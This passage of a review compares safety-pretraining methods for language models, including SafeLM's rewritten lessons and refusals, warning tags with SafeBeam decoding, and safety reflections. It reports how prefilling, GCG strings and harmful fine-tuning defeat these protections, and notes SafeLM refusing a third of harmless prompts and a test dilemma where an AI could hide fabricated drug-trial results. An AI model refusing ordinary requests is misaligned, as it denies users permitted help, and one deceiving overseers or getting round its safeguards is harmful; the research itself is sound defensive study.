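| DPO with the original suffix, five votes per rollout | 85.4 | 91.1 |
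| DPO with rollouts only, five votes | – | 88.9 |
| Baseline in the self-judging experiments, rollouts only, eight votes | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| The same with self-judging | 94.2 | 94.6 |

In the self-judging experiments, the baseline with eight rollouts scored seven points above its earlier counterpart. These experiments left out the original suffix and used eight votes for safety and eight for quality, but the paper doesn't attribute the gap to these changes or explain the asterisk on the baseline rows in the appendix. More votes make the scores less noisy, which might explain the gap by giving DPO better pairs. The fairest estimate of what self-judging added to a single continuation is the difference within the later experiments, about two points.

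The 98.2% should be compared with results from other models that also had eight attempts, because picking the best of eight makes any model look safer. When the small Llama judge picked, the earlier method reached 96.8%. The original 1.4B Llama, with no safety training, reached 90.2%, nearly the same as the 91.1% that the main safety run achieved with one continuation. On XSTest's unsafe requests, the original model's score rose from an average of 43.6% to 81.0%, far above the main run's 49.0%. A developer who can run eight attempts per answer and a separate judge could get much of the benefit without retraining the model. Training reduces the compute needed for each answer afterwards, and self-judging removes the need to run a second model.

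Surprisingly, choosing continuations by the model's own verdicts worked better than using the judge it had learned from, which reached 97.0% on the same model. This may be because the model has access to the prefix when it writes its verdict, while the judge doesn't.

The mathematics experiments in the same paper suggest a limit to this training. A program could check each answer, so the group could reward the model for correct verdicts rather than for matching a judge's. On easy school problems, the trained model accepted 95.5% of its correct solutions but caught only 45.3% of the wrong ones. On graduate-level science questions, which the training hadn't covered, its verdicts were 51.8% accurate, which is about chance. Its ability to judge safety may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar material. No program can check whether a reply is safe, so the model also learns its judge's mistakes.

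In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues also train a model to monitor the safety of the preceding text, by inserting short reflections into pretraining pages at regular intervals. They argue that safe data isn't enough, since a model might combine harmless knowledge into harmful behaviour. Their reflections apply to any text that comes before them, while the verdicts in Tan's method apply to the continuation the model has just written and let software discard it.

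### Shared prompts, small models and costly rollouts

All the safe rates above depend on one short question, which the training judge and the test judge both answered without seeing the prefix. A flaw in that question would therefore affect both training and testing.

The test judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is also slightly inconsistent. In one comparison, it picked the best of eight continuations and then scored its own picks. On ToxiGen, with the original Llama, those picks scored 86.8%, while the small judge's picks scored 89.0%. A perfectly consistent judge would never score its own picks lower than another judge's, so at least part of a gap of two or three points can come from randomness in its votes.

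Another concern is that every safety run used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues address a related objection, that the small model had merely acquired the abilities of its larger judge. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the judge, and it scored 71.0% on safety and won 66.1% of quality comparisons. The trained 1.4B model beat it on both measures, and even the original small model was safer, so size alone doesn't make a base model safe. However, the judge had been through post-training, so the policy model may still have learned its behavior from the judge, which is how the method is meant to work. The larger model also remained far better on the multiple-choice tests, at 63.1 against 49.1.

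The researchers measured safety before post-training, but most users interact with a model after it. Their five tests don't include prefilling attacks or optimized attack strings, and they don't check whether benign fine-tuning would undo the gains. A model that writes harmless forum posts might be easier to turn into a safe assistant, or the difference might disappear once ordinary safety training teaches both models to refuse.

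The method takes a lot of compute because of the rollouts. The original suffix and 16 rollouts give 17 candidates, which form 136 pairs. Five votes on each pair and five on each candidate's safety come to 765 verdicts per prefix, each with a short piece of reasoning. Over 2,000 steps, the method would need around 390 million verdicts to improve the model's handling of 128 tokens at a time.

The group tried having the judge compare each rollout only with the original suffix, which cut the comparisons from 136 to 16. The safe rate fell only to 89.0%, but quality on unsafe prefixes dropped from 77.7% to 51.9%, almost back to the original Llama's level. They leave faster judging as an open problem. Self-judging may save some computation, because a model trained with it on four rollouts (92.6%) matched the baseline with eight (92.3%).

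Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower than next-token training, but say that training on suffixes and rewrites alone, which is possible early in pretraining, might not be much slower. Their larger argument is that computing power keeps growing while the supply of fresh web text may run out. Extra computing would then add little to ordinary pretraining, so a slower method that makes better use of the same text would be worthwhile. This is a reasonable bet, but their tables suggest a way to improve safety with less computing, since supervised training on rewrites got two thirds of the gain without rollouts.

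Other groups' work supports the idea of building in safety early but has not checked these numbers. Maini and colleagues, for example, do all the rewriting beforehand, so they need no rollouts or judge during pretraining.

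## Rewriting whole pages as lessons and refusals

In the SafeLM recipe, a page's safety score determines whether the model trains on the page itself or on text written to replace it. Pages that score 0 go into training unchanged. For pages that score 1 to 3, a language model writes lessons on the same subject, which form a dataset named SafeWeb. Pages that score 4 or 5 supply material for RefuseWeb, a set of dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A third dataset, Moral Education, rewrites those dialogues as short articles. The bins thread might score 2 or 4, so it could lead to either SafeWeb lessons or a RefuseWeb dialogue.

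### SafeWeb: lessons for schoolchildren

SafeWeb has about 100 billion tokens in seven formats. For each page, the software picks a format at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a TED talk, a children's video or a conversation between two friends. Llama 3.1-8B then rewrites the page in that format. Tan and colleagues later built their own rewriter from the same small model.

The published prompts ask Llama to write for middle-school pupils, aged about 11 to 14, and set much the same rules for every format. Llama must keep the page's main ideas but drop wording that is harmful, traumatic or close to propaganda. It must explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, right next to that idea. Every sentence must be harmless even when quoted alone, and most formats end on a constructive note.

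Suppose the bins thread scores 2 and is rewritten as a conversation between friends. One girl tells another that people on her street argued about bins and that somebody called a family an unkind name. She adds that names like that hurt people and don't get the bins moved. Her friend wonders what the neighbours could have said instead, and they decide to ask a parent. The rewrite keeps the quarrel and the complaint but leaves out "lazy pigs", because including it would break the rule about quotation.

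Maini and colleagues arrived at these rules by trial and error. When they asked for a high-level summary, the model left out important details, and a lesson without the facts is little better than deleting the page. When they asked for a disclaimer as well, the text became wordy and still missed key points. The best results came from telling the model that students had to learn the material and asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud. The group also had GPT-4o write ideal versions and suggest changes to the prompt.

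The rules still conflict. A lesson on segregation can summarize a politician's speech but can hardly quote it, since the quotation would be harmful on its own. Rewriting may distort mild pages more. A score of 1 covers "damn" and passing mentions of alcohol, so a restaurant review that praises the wine could become a talk to twelve-year-olds about why alcohol is a sensitive subject. With enough pages like that, a model might learn to add a caution whenever wine comes up.

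### RefuseWeb and Moral Education

The RefuseWeb prompt specifies a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The user's request must contain something harmful from the original page, in a category such as harassment, hacking, fraud or disinformation. The assistant acknowledges the request without judging the person, says clearly that it can't help, briefly explains why and, where it makes sense, offers an alternative.

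The model that writes the dialogue takes the subject from the page and makes up the user's request. If the bins thread scored 4, for example, the user might ask for a post that compares the family at number 14 to pigs and tells them to move out. The assistant could reply that stray bins are annoying but that it can't write something meant to humiliate a family, and offer to draft a friendly reminder about collection day.

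The Moral Education prompt turns a dialogue like this into text that resembles a page on an educational website. The writing model removes the two speakers, uses the third person, adds headings and focuses on the principle behind the refusal. Here the result might be an article on raising a problem with a neighbour, which advises readers to describe the problem without commenting on the neighbour's character.

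RefuseWeb and Moral Education are much smaller than SafeWeb. *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, locuslab's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 14.8 million rows for SafeWeb, 1.65 million for RefuseWeb and 2.81 million for Moral Education. The public copies may not match what the group trained on. If SafeWeb's 14.8 million rows held 100 billion tokens, each would average about 6,800 tokens, far longer than a typical web page. Moral Education also has more rows than its source has dialogues.

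### Reading about harm instead of reading it

Tan's method keeps the insult, but SafeLM's three datasets leave it out, so the model is trained on raw abuse mostly from pages that the scorer wrongly gave a 0. Developers can therefore train on all of the new text with the ordinary loss, without masking an abusive opening.

RefuseWeb comes closest to pairing an unsafe prefix with a safe continuation, because its dialogues follow a harmful request with a decent reply. But the requests are tidy synthetic sentences addressed to an assistant, unlike the posts by annoyed strangers in a real thread, so the dialogues give the model little practice at joining an argument that has already started.

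### Safety before and after fine-tuning

Maini's group trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and tested them at three stages. A base model continues text instead of answering requests, so for the first stage the group rewrote existing harmful requests as openings to complete. A request for a threatening note might become "Here is a note that will frighten the neighbours:". The model with ordinary pretraining completed 44% of these openings harmfully, and SafeLM completed 11% harmfully.

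The judge came from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Under its instructions, very short or vague answers don't count as harmful behaviour, and neither does text that only discusses the behaviour. A base model can therefore pass by lecturing on why the behaviour is wrong, and SafeWeb contains many such lectures. This is a good outcome for safety, but it doesn't show that the base model has learned to refuse.

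The group then trained all the models to follow instructions, using the same mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples. It describes every model's attack success rate as near zero on four collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench, so at this stage a developer would have had no reason to prefer SafeLM.

The difference appeared after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data. Maini and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked answers, and report that the ordinary model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled while SafeLM's rose only marginally. Every GSM8K example is a question followed by a full answer, so a plausible explanation is that the model relearns the habit of answering whatever it is asked. This would fit the finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of a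 reply.

"Near zero" and "marginally" are a little too favorable. The ordinary model ended at 38.8%, so if its rate nearly quadrupled, it started at about 10%. SafeLM with only the three synthetic datasets ended at 20.0%, which is too high for a marginal rise from near zero. The description better fits the version that also uses warning tags, which reached 8.4%.

### What each dataset added

To separate the effects of the datasets, the group trained a series of models and measured each one's attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The group also ran the base models on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reported scores on GSM8K and the trivia test TriviaQA separately. These benchmark results don't include the model with only SafeWeb and RefuseWeb.

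| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average of nine tests | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% |
| Pages scoring 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% |
| Score 0 and SafeWeb | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| Score 0, SafeWeb and RefuseWeb | 25.1% | – | – | – |
| All of these and Moral Education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% |

Moral Education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, the smallest gain, compared with 10.2 for SafeWeb and 8.5 for RefuseWeb. Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain, but it produced the lowest rate only because it came last. The order of the steps could also affect their size. Moral Education repeats the content of RefuseWeb in another form, so it might have gained more if the group had added it first.

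#### Equal budgets

The names of the training runs suggest that the compared models trained on the same amount of text. Otherwise, a model trained only on the safest pages might be worse simply because it had fewer pages. One run that locuslab has published has a name that includes "score0_mix_rephrase123_with_mild_refusal45", which matches the allotment of pages by score, and ends in "600B", which matches a total of 600 billion tokens. Other runs in the list have the same total. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* also gives a maximum of 600 billion tokens.

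In the group's follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained every model on 600 billion tokens, including one trained only on safe pages. The earlier ablation very probably used the same number of tokens for each model.

Because the token budget is fixed, each new dataset replaces other text. One pass through SafeWeb's 100 billion tokens would fill a sixth of the budget and displace that much safe web text, or repeats of it. The table therefore shows the effect of replacing ordinary safe pages with lessons and refusals, not the effect of training on more text.

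The refusal data made up very little of the training tokens unless the group repeated it many times. RefuseWeb and Moral Education have about 4.5 million rows between them. At 500 tokens a row, which is a guess, that is 2.2 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the total. Together they cut the attack success rate by 13.6 points. SafeWeb cut it by 10.2 points and probably used many times as many tokens. A developer with limited computing power might reasonably start with the refusals, although no model in the table was trained on RefuseWeb without SafeWeb.

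### What the safety cost

The average benchmark score barely changed, ranging from 42.7% to 43.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% with raw data to 4.7% with all three datasets. This is weak evidence of a real loss, because models this small can barely solve such problems before fine-tuning and the score went up and down between versions. Still, mathematics is the skill a developer would most likely want from the later fine-tuning, and the researchers don't report how well the fine-tuned models solved math problems.

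The results on factual knowledge conflict. Maini's group wanted SafeWeb to preserve facts that deletion would lose, but the model trained with SafeWeb did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the model trained on only the safest pages. In the follow-up, the model trained with the synthetic datasets from the start did better, scoring 12.7% on TriviaQA against 6.0% for the safe-only model. The two papers describe nearly the same training setup, yet their safe-only models scored 34.6% and 6.0% on the same test. Something else must have differed, perhaps the way the test was run, so it remains unclear how much knowledge the lessons preserve.

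The group also tested for over-refusal. They sampled 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects from PHTest and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. The paper's accounts of the result differ. The introduction reports a modest downside, the results section reports none, and the chart caption describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful.

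A sample of 300 requests is too small to choose between these. If a model refused 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points either way, so a five-point difference between two models could easily be chance. The categories also don't capture moralizing, a likely side effect of training on so many lessons. A reply that lectures about alcohol before recommending a wine would still count as helpful, even though it would annoy most users.

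Sam and colleagues ran a similar check with Alpaca, a set of mostly ordinary instructions. Models trained on the synthetic data from early in pretraining complied slightly more often than models trained on it only late or not at all. This makes a large over-refusal problem less likely, though models rarely refuse ordinary instructions anyway.

### Why the safest pages made a worse model

The most surprising figure in the ablation is the 43.8% for the model that read only pages with a score of 0. Maini's group attributes it to a lack of exposure, on the grounds that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. The direct evidence is the five-point gap between that model and the one trained on raw data. If the test had about 1,000 requests, roughly the size of the group's public set of base-model prompts, the standard error of the gap would be

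$$\sqrt{\frac{0.388 \times 0.612}{1000} + \frac{0.438 \times 0.562}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The gap is a little over twice that, so luck in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain all of it. Luck in training might. The group gives one figure per recipe, and another run with a different random seed could move either figure by a few points.

In the follow-up, the safe-only base model was again the least safe under ordinary sampling. The other models all trained on the synthetic datasets, and none trained on raw pages, so the results confirm that the lessons and refusals help but can't show whether training on abusive text does.

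The ablation is evidence against the simplest form of the exposure explanation. The model trained on the most raw unsafe text did second worst. Adding SafeWeb, which strips out the abusive wording, lowered the rate twice as much as putting the raw unsafe pages back. If exposure helps, exposure to the subjects seems to be the part that matters, and a model can get that without training on the abuse.

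The scoring rubric makes this plausible. Even brief mentions of politics, religion or crime score above 0, so the safest pages lack much ordinary adult conversation as well as hate speech. A model that has read little about fraud may not realise that a message asking customers for their card numbers is a scam, and may help write one.

#### Practice at refusing

The other obvious explanation is that the safe-only model was trained on too few refusals. People seldom refuse requests in writing on the web, which would explain why the raw-data model was nearly as bad. It would also explain why RefuseWeb had such a large effect for its size, since its dialogues closely resemble the test, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant has to decline.

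Refusal practice can't fully explain the lower attack success rate, because SafeWeb reduced it before RefuseWeb was added, and SafeWeb consists of talks and conversations about sensitive subjects rather than refusals. All the models had also been trained on refusals during instruction tuning. But SafeWeb's style is a confound. A safety-trained Llama wrote all of it in a cautious, explanatory style, and a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such text may fall back on that style when given a harmful request. The judge doesn't count a discussion of harmful behaviour as harmful, so the style alone could lower the attack success rate.

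A useful control would have Llama rewrite harmless pages in the same seven formats. If a model trained on those did as well as one trained on SafeWeb, the benefit would come from the style and not from the sensitive subjects. The equivalent control for RefuseWeb would be dialogues in which the assistant helps with harmless requests. The ablation includes neither control, so exposure, refusal practice and style all remain possible explanations.

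#### Recognition and timing

Sam and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the problem is a failure to recognise harm. They introduced synthetic data at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, they trained the models only on safe pages. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell safe pages from unsafe ones, as Li's group had done with toxic text.

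The models that got the synthetic data earliest separated the two kinds of page best, although the effect was slight without warning tags. But under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got it after 20% or 60% of training. This suggests that failing to recognise harm was not the main problem, because the models that recognised it best were not the safest.

The group acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because a later start also means fewer tokens of synthetic data, so amount and timing change together. They point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing matters too. They guess that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns about harm.

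After benign fine-tuning, the results favoured starting at the beginning or 20% of the way through, though the group doesn't claim that a single schedule is best. Under ordinary sampling, the schedule made no noticeable difference to attacks that use optimized strings of text, so none of the data mixtures gave much extra protection against them.

These results also qualify the original paper's Outer Onion Hypothesis, which holds that later training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour, but that whatever the model absorbs early in pretraining lies close to the core and is much harder to remove. The follow-up suggests that lessons about harm don't have to start at the beginning. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the models that started late had read only safe pages until then and had little harmful text to absorb. A direct test would give a model raw pages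 for the first 20% of pretraining, then switch to SafeLM's mixture, and check whether abuse learned from those pages came back after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

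## Keeping harmful pages and adding warnings or reflections

SafeLM's lessons and refusals keep the subject of a harmful page but not its wording. A developer can also keep the original wording and add a signal that marks it as abuse. The model still learns to write the pile-on about number 14. Whether it does so for a user depends on what the signal does after pretraining, which is the main difference between methods of this kind.

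### Good and bad labels

Korbak and colleagues tried the idea in 2023 under the name conditional training. A classifier scores each sentence, or each line of a computer program, and software puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model then trains on the labelled text with the ordinary objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(c_i, x^i \mid c_{<i}, x^{<i}), \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

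Here x^i is the i-th sentence, c_i is its label, R is the classifier's score and t is a threshold.

In the bins thread, the first two posts might get good labels, and the insult and the pile-on might get bad ones. In other threads, somebody answers an insult decently, and that answer gets a good label. The model therefore trains on decent replies to abuse that people wrote, not a rewriter, and a developer can prompt with the good label to get more of them.

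The model also learns to predict the labels, so when generating text it could produce a bad label and then continue with bad text. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes how the group prevented this. In tests for toxicity and leaked personal information, they set the probability of both labels to zero. In tests on Python code, where "bad" meant breaking the language's style guide, they blocked only the bad label, so the model could still write a good label before each new line.

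Conditional training gave the best trade-off between good behaviour and general ability of the five objectives that Korbak and colleagues compared on these three tasks. It also produced much better behaviour than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. The models were small, with around 100 million parameters.

Training with the labels made the models somewhat worse at predicting text written by GPT-3. The thesis suggests that this is because GPT-3's text was unfamiliar without labels, which users' prompts also lack.

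### SafeLM's warning tag

Maini and colleagues tag only harmful text. When their scorer flags a passage as unsafe, software inserts copies of a special token, which stands for "potentially unsafe content", at random positions. The number of copies equals 5% of the passage's length in tokens, so a flagged thread of 1,000 tokens would get about 50, many of them in the middle of a sentence.

The loss stays the same, and the model learns to predict the tags like any other token. In flagged text the next token is a tag about 5% of the time, and in safe text it never is, so the best prediction is roughly

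$$P(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{text is unsafe} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If the model gives the tag a probability of 4%, it is estimating about an 80% chance that the text is the kind the scorer flags. The tag is, in effect, a built-in safety classifier that produces a new score after every token.

Random placement may weaken this classifier. A flagged passage has only a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of running for 100 tokens without a tag, so a long untagged stretch is strong evidence that a text is safe, whatever it contains. Text that users paste in never has tags, so after a long hostile thread the model might give the tag far too low a probability. A fixed alarm threshold would then fail, but a method that only compares possible continuations with one another would be affected less.

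The group also tried tagging 3% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

### One step of SafeBeam

The tag does nothing by itself during generation, so Maini and colleagues designed SafeBeam, a decoding algorithm that uses it. SafeBeam modifies beam search, which keeps several partial texts (beams), extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the extensions with the highest overall probability. Before that last step, SafeBeam computes how likely the model would be to produce a tag after each extension and discards the half of the extensions with the highest tag probabilities.

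Suppose the software is writing the fourth post in the bins thread with two beams, "They should" and "Has anyone", whose log probabilities so far are −1.0 and −1.6. Each beam has three possible next words, which makes six candidates. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Probability of the new word | Total log probability | Chance of a tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should move | 0.5 | −1.69 | 4.0% | Discarded for tag |
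| They should put | 0.2 | −2.61 | 1.0% | Kept |
| They should get | 0.1 | −3.30 | 3.0% | Discarded for tag |
| Has anyone asked | 0.4 | −2.52 | 0.4% | Kept |
| Has anyone told | 0.2 | −3.21 | 1.5% | Too improbable |
| Has anyone reported | 0.1 | −3.90 | 2.0% | Discarded for tag |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "They should move" and "Has anyone asked", with the first scoring much higher. SafeBeam keeps "Has anyone asked" and "They should put", and a few steps later the post may read "Has anyone asked them about it?" The model has still learned the pile-on, but SafeBeam makes it less likely to appear in the output.

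SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, even when all of them are harmless. In a soup recipe, the tag probabilities might be 0.001% and 0.002%, and SafeBeam could discard the best word because of that difference. When every candidate is harmful, it still keeps the least harmful half. SafeBeam is also slow because it runs the model on every candidate to get its tag probability, while ordinary beam search runs the model only on the candidates it keeps. With N next words per beam, SafeBeam needs about N times the computation.

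### The 8.4% figure needs SafeBeam

The headline result of *Safety Pretraining* is a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. The 8.4% almost certainly depends on steering with the tag, though Maini and colleagues don't make this clear in the abstract, where they list steering among their methods. A model trained on the three synthetic datasets without tags had a rate of 20.0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. In figures that separate the two ways of decoding, the safety-pretrained model's rate was 23.0% with ordinary decoding and 8.3% with SafeBeam. *Beyond Safe Data*, by Li and colleagues, also describes the tags as substantially less effective without SafeBeam.

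On these numbers, the tags alone brought no improvement. About 19 points of the 30-point fall came from the lessons and refusals, and the other 12 or so came from combining the tags with SafeBeam. The 11% reported for SafeLM's base model also seems to depend on SafeBeam, since the figure was 28.8% with ordinary decoding. A developer who uses ordinary decoding should therefore expect something near 20%, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave SafeBeam out.

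Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tags have to be added during pretraining. Tagging during pretraining gave an attack success rate of about 8% after fine-tuning on mathematics, while tagging only during instruction tuning gave about 30%. They conclude that the model has to learn the association between tag and harm early. But the two models may have differed in more than the timing of the tags. The 30% model had "standard pretraining", a phrase that elsewhere in the paper means raw web pages. If it means the same here, that model also missed the lessons and refusals, which on their own lowered the attack success rate by 19 points. The 22-point gap would then be weak evidence that the timing of the tags matters.

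### A verdict after every hundred words

Li and colleagues criticize the random placement for a different reason, which is that a tag can come before the harm it is meant to flag and so can't serve as a judgment of any specific text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining (June 2026), puts a judgment after every stretch of text, harmless or not.

The software splits each document into sentences and merges them into segments of up to 100 words. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, labels each segment. The software adds the word "Safe" between two markers after each safe segment, and "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence, after each unsafe one. After an unsafe label, it also adds the token that normally ends a document, so that the language model learns to stop there. It then rejoins the segments and their labels in the original order.

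If Qwen3Guard flagged the third post in the bins thread, the model would learn to follow "lazy pigs" with a verdict and then stop. Tan's rewrites instead teach the model to continue the thread, with somebody offering to knock at number 14.

Post-training follows the same pattern. Each example answer starts with a verdict on the user's prompt and has another verdict after every segment. The model writes the verdicts itself and the end token stops the output, so no special decoding is needed.

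#### Recognizing unsafe text

Li's group pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, then trained it to follow instructions. They compared it with a model trained on the verdicts only in post-training to find out what pretraining contributed. The test combined several collections of harmful and harmless requests with answers. A base model had written many of the answers.

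| Reflections in | Recall on unsafe answers | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.4% | 97.8% | 88.2% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 91.2% | 94.9% | 93.0% |

Pretraining with reflections cut the share of missed unsafe answers by more than half but caused a few more false alarms. The model caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, almost the same as the 91.3% that its teacher, Qwen3Guard, caught in the group's comparison of classifiers. That is probably close to the ceiling for a model trained on Qwen3Guard's labels. In the same comparison, the classifier that SafeLM's developers released caught 70.2%, although they had built it for web pages.

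The teacher passed 96.4% of the safe answers but only 62.6% of the safe prompts. Post-training has the model copy these judgments at the start of every reply, so it might learn to flag harmless requests, such as one containing a pasted quarrel about bins. The group tested for over-refusal on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection, where 96.0% of replies were helpful, against 93.7% for the model without reflections. Ordinary instructions rarely contain abuse, so this result doesn't settle whether the model wrongly flags harmless requests that do.

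#### Attacks on a finished model

The group attacked the models in two ways without changing their weights. In the prefilling attack, they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the GCG attack, a program searched for a string that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. A judge then decided whether each reply tended to comply, and the table gives the percentage that did.

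| Model | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Reflections in pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Reflections in post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Reflections in both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| SafeLM | 60.9 | 24.9 | 23.6 |

Using reflections only in pretraining either didn't help or made things worse, because post-training didn't teach the assistant to keep writing them. Post-training alone produced most of the improvement, about four fifths of it on the prefilling attack. Adding pretraining lowered the rate further, from 17.7% to 7.5%. That gain matters to a developer, but it has to be weighed against the work of labelling a whole corpus. The optimized pipeline processed 100 billion tokens in about 3,200 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, or about 17 days on eight of them.

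In one successful defence, the group gave the model the start of an answer to a request about breaking into a car. The model wrote one garbled step about a wedge, labelled it as a non-violent illegal act and stopped. Up to 100 words of unsafe text therefore still reach the user unless the software holds back each segment until the model has labelled it.

For a smaller model of 360 million parameters, placing verdicts every 100 words was the safest setting on all three tests. Under prefilling, the compliance rate was 21.2% with verdicts every 100 words, 27.0% at 200 words, 39.4% at 300 and 33.0% at 1,000, so it didn't rise steadily with segment length.

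The group also trained models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every size, the most robust model was the one trained on reflections in both pretraining and post-training. But as size increased, models trained on reflections only in post-training quickly caught up at recognizing unsafe text. Li and colleagues suggest that large models might need reflections only in the later part of pretraining, which would avoid much of the labelling.

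#### Attacks through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to resist, and the result depends on who controls the model. The main experiments assume a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights. For every model tested, the researchers mixed about 30 of its original post-training examples into the customer's data. For the reflection model, they also started each reply with the opening marker of a verdict, which more or less forces the model to judge the request first.

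With both measures in place, the rate of unsafe replies stayed at zero after fine-tuning on school mathematics and rose to only 7.0% after fine-tuning on openly harmful answers. The harmful fine-tuning raised the rate above 75% for both SafeLM and the model without reflections. SafeLM's rate still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam switched on, so its protection mostly fails against someone who tries to remove it.

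Without the two measures, which anyone with a copy of the weights can skip, the reflection model's rates were 20.8% after training on mathematics and 79.5% after training on the harmful data. The group tried adding to each verdict a short hint about what the next segment would contain. This made the model even harder to attack by prefilling (0.3%), but the rate after ordinary mathematics training still rose from zero to 33.5%. So the lasting protection comes largely from the company's control over fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues say that open weights remain an unsolved problem.

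#### Comparing numbers across groups

The two groups' results for base models also show that such figures can't be compared directly across studies. Li and colleagues tested their ordinary base model on the harmful openings that SafeLM's developers had published, and it completed 9.9% of them harmfully. Maini's ordinary base model had completed 44% harmfully. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters and the same architecture, but their training mixtures and the length of training differed, and the judging may have differed too. Reflections reduced Li's figure from 9.9% to 2.9%, which is a fair comparison because everything else stayed the same, but that 2.9% can't be meaningfully compared with SafeLM's 11%.

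The developers' own tests left the extent of SafeLM's over-refusal unclear, but it looks worse in tests by others. In Li's tests, SafeLM declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, saying the style was not culturally appropriate. Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training instead, it refused 17.3%, close to the rate for their other models, and its attack success rate rose. This suggests that most of the excess caution came from the post-training rather than from the lessons and refusals in the pretraining data.

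### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

Synthetic Persona Pretraining (Minder and colleagues, August 2026) uses first-person reflections that are short paragraphs rather than one-word verdicts. They are meant to give the model a character as well as warn it about harmful text. Qwen3.5-35B, a much larger open model, writes them from a constitution (a set of numbered principles about how an assistant should behave) and cites the principles that apply. The reflections average 53 tokens and never exceed 128.

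Every document that SafeLM's classifier scored 3 or above got a reflection, as did a random sample of harmless documents containing the same number of tokens. These were 51.4 million documents in all, about a tenth of the corpus. The reflections added 2.7 billion tokens to a total of 500 billion, or 0.55%.

The group included harmless pages so that the new voice would not depend on harmful text. If reflections followed only insults and threats, a model could learn to use the voice only in those contexts, and it might never appear in the everyday tasks, such as recipes and spreadsheets, that make up most of an assistant's work. In a test on a smaller model, reflections on both kinds of page made the model better at following the constitution and resisting attacks than reflections on either kind alone.

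The loss excludes the marker token before each reflection, so the model trains only on the words after it. In post-training, the same marker opens the assistant's turn. The group also rewrote the post-training data, with 300,000 conversations in which the generator answers as the character from the reflections would. A tenth of the prompts concern safety.

#### Early and late reflections

The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, all with the same post-training:

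- an ordinary model, trained on the plain corpus
- a filtered model, which got no training on the harmful documents
- an early model, which met reflections throughout pretraining
- a late model, which met them only in the final stage, when developers lower the learning rate
- a model that met them both throughout and again at the end

The late model was given the annotated documents a second time but trained only on the reflections in them, so it and the early model trained on the same tokens in a different order. This isolates the effect of timing much better than adding reflections at different points and letting the amount of reflection text vary.

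The group then had the models choose between options in moral dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The group counts hiding them as deception. On these dilemmas the early model scored 19 percentage points higher than the late model and 18 higher than the ordinary one. It also scored 14 points higher than the late model on the harder questions in a test of the constitution that the group wrote itself. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the ordinary, filtered and late models ranked learning and creativity highest.

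Most of this advantage appeared only at the larger scale. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model scored about 4 points higher on the dilemmas than the late model and 2 points higher than the ordinary one. Minder and colleagues think the growth suggests that small experiments understate the benefit of early training. The result is encouraging, but two scales and one training run for each recipe are not enough to establish a trend.

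The dilemmas also don't test how a model acts. Models this small tend to hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the group compared the probabilities that each model gave to the listed options. A model that leans towards "report the results" might still do something else when it is working with the drug company's files.

The results were different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. All three models with reflections resisted them better than the ordinary and filtered models, but the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better. The group guesses that training on reflections late in pretraining strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. A developer concerned just with jailbreaks could therefore add reflections only to the last part of pretraining.

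#### What the reflections have to contain

The group varied the recipe on the smaller model, changing one thing at a time.

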